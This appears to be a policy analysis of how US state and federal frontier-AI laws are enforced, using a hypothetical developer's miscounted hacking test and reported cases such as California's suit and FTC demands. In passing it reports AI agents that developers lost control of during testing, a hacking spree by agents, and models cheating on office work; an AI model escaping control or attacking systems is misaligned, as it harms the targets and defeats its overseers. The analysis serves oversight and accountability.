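Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek. New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists almost the same violations. Neither law requires the state to show that a violation was intentional. Larkfield's honest mistake could therefore count as a violation, although a court would consider its severity when setting the penalty.

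To win, the state's lawyers would have to show which version of the framework applied, that L4 reached the threshold, and that Larkfield released L4 without the extra safeguards. The framework is public and the release is easy to date, so the dispute would be over whether L4 reached the threshold.

Larkfield's rule requires safeguards if a model breaks into "at least half of a set of practice networks". The state would use the transcripts to show that four networks never worked, so L4 broke into 18 out of 36. Larkfield's lawyers would answer that the set had 40 networks and 18 is less than half of 40. The state has the better argument, since on Larkfield's reading a company could pass any such test by switching off enough servers. But the rule doesn't specify how to count crashed networks, and courts are often reluctant to impose penalties under unclear wording.

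Without the transcripts, the state would have only a results file showing 45% and perhaps an engineer who remembers some crashes, which is probably not enough.

### Proving a false statement

Larkfield also told the public that L4 remained below the company's threshold. All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. All three exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes for California.

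The state would have to prove more here than for the broken framework:

| What the state must show | Evidence in the L4 case | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was about catastrophic risk or the framework | The published sentence | Strong, since it mentions the threshold |
| It was false or misleading | The recount from the transcripts | Strong, if the state's reading of "half" is right |
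| It was material, or important enough to matter to a reader | The safeguards that L4 should have had | Fairly strong |
| The exception doesn't apply | The release memo, the engineer's message, interviews | Weak |

The exception applies only if Larkfield's statement was both honest and reasonable. The managers honestly believed the 45% figure in their memo. It is less clear that publishing on that basis was reasonable, because an engineer had already noticed the crashes and nobody had checked. If the engineer had sent her message to the managers, Larkfield would have great difficulty relying on the exception. If she had only mentioned the crashes over lunch, the exception would probably protect the company.

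The ban is also limited by the definition of catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to KPMG's *State AI safety laws*. A company that understated how often its model cheats on office work might not have made a statement about catastrophic risk, although general consumer protection law could still apply.

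### Promising little and writing down less

A lawyer who wanted only to protect Larkfield would tell it to keep its promises vague, publish as little as the law allows, and discourage engineers from raising concerns in chat messages. Each step would make a penalty less likely but would also make the safety work worse.

The penalties are too small to do much to discourage this. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest these laws cover, a $1 million penalty is less than one day's revenue. Neither California's nor New York's penalty section specifies how to count violations, so selling L4 for 100 days without the safeguards could count as one violation or 100. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 had ceilings of $10 million and $30 million. The final ceilings are one-tenth as high.

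Three changes would help. Baseline standards of the kind that California's Governor recommended in November would apply whatever a company's framework promised, so the company could not escape obligations by writing a vague one. A legislature could also bar a company from relying on a test unless it can produce the records, so that deleting them would hurt its defence rather than help it. And because penalties depend on severity, an attorney general could announce in advance that a breach the company found, fixed and reported will bring a much smaller penalty than one it hid. These measures work best together. For instance, without a duty to keep records, a company may expect nobody to discover a breach, and leniency would then give it little reason to report one.

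Employees can partly make up for missing records because they remember what the company didn't write down. California and Illinois protect staff who report catastrophic risks or violations, and Connecticut has adopted similar protections. California also lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. With a tip about the crashed servers, an official would know which file to demand and could avoid months of reading.

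### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in hacking ability, and the group argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior at that level, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

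The complaint is an allegation, and a private group can't sue for penalties under SB 53, so the group needs the Attorney General to act on it. The dispute resembles the argument over "half of the networks" because both sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise. An outsider could spot the mismatch only because the framework and the model's system card were both public and fairly specific.

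### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. It has no statute specific to frontier AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what the company's files show.

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The same person said the FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. Testing bodies may hold transcripts that the developer lacks, so demands to them could help regulators check whether a company's own file is complete.

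Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Companies can contest such demands, and the FTC has to go to federal court to enforce them. Even if the FTC proves deception, a first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks the order. So far the FTC has made no findings against either company.

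### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. No court has ruled on these claims.

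The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state spent weeks using its strongest tool short of a lawsuit without getting the internal files. Johnson (2026) had asked OpenAI for comment when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* appeared.

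According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A month earlier, the company had published 19 cases. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and only the underlying records could show how much they overlap.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are conditions that harm or endanger the community. It doesn't cite SB 53's penalty section, but the state could still use SB 53 because the unfair competition law lets it rely on violations of other statutes. The older laws are attractive because the state can argue that testing was dangerous in itself, without first showing that OpenAI violated a specific statement in a framework.

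Florida took a similar route in June, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT under laws on deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, among others (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A regulator without a frontier AI law can therefore get a company's test records through discovery if a judge lets the case go ahead.

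### Secrecy, and sharing between states

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests. Companies will report more candidly if rivals and hackers can't read the reports. But outside researchers can't check them either, and the public can't tell whether an office read them. New York and California plan to publish yearly summaries, but with the incidents anonymised and combined.

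Published documents pose a different problem because the company decides what to black out. California requires the company to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. An official who read "Removed: details of attack methods" would know roughly what to ask for.

New York's office may pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. KPMG lists incident reports and reports from employees as the material California's Attorney General may pass on. Sharing would be valuable even if every state received the same facts. Larkfield would have to describe an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and an official with both reports could see what changed between them. The official could start by asking about any changes, though these might be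 honest, since investigators learn more over time.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York exempts shared reports from its own public-records law, but it can't exempt them from another state's, even if they are sent securely. Before sending anything sensitive, the office should get a written agreement on who may read it and what happens if a journalist asks for it.

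### Federal bills that rely less on company files

Most state powers apply after a company has tested its model and written up the results. Several proposals in Congress would involve officials earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 comparison in the publication Transformer, covers three of them. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

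| Proposal | Main idea | What it might have changed at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | An evaluator might have seen the servers crash |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release | Officials could have asked for the transcripts before L4 went on sale |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A regulator with evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator might have tested L4 itself |

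A fourth bill, from Senators Schatz and Warner, would create an AI Safety Board in the same department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At that rate, Larkfield's penalties for a single violation would exceed California's $1 million ceiling on the fifth day.

Requiring approval before release would change the incentives most. Under the state laws, a missing record makes the government's case harder, but if Larkfield needed permission to sell L4, a missing record would delay its own release, because officials could wait until it ran the test again. Requiring approval would also delay safe and useful models, and a company could still submit a neat file that concealed a server crash.

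Evaluators inside the company would see things that are never recorded, such as a test that staff abandoned or a worry someone raised in a meeting. But a few people can't watch thousands of test runs, so they would still depend on good logs for most of their work. They might also grow close to the staff they work with. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk and let them compare how different developers test for the same danger.

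Both approaches need far more skilled officials than the government now has. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose duties form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A law that depends on severe-risk tests can't work until someone is able to run and interpret them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which gives the government some time to hire.

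The federal government already has some influence over releases through the voluntary framework it completed in August but did not publish. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. If so, its secrecy is a weakness that a public approval law could avoid, because outsiders can't tell what evidence a company has to show or whether officials ask the same of every company.

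A federal law could also reduce what the states receive. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) called the latest attempt to override state AI laws. If the state laws remain in force, each lets developers meet some of its duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). In New York, a company that does this for incident reports must still send the state a copy at the same time.
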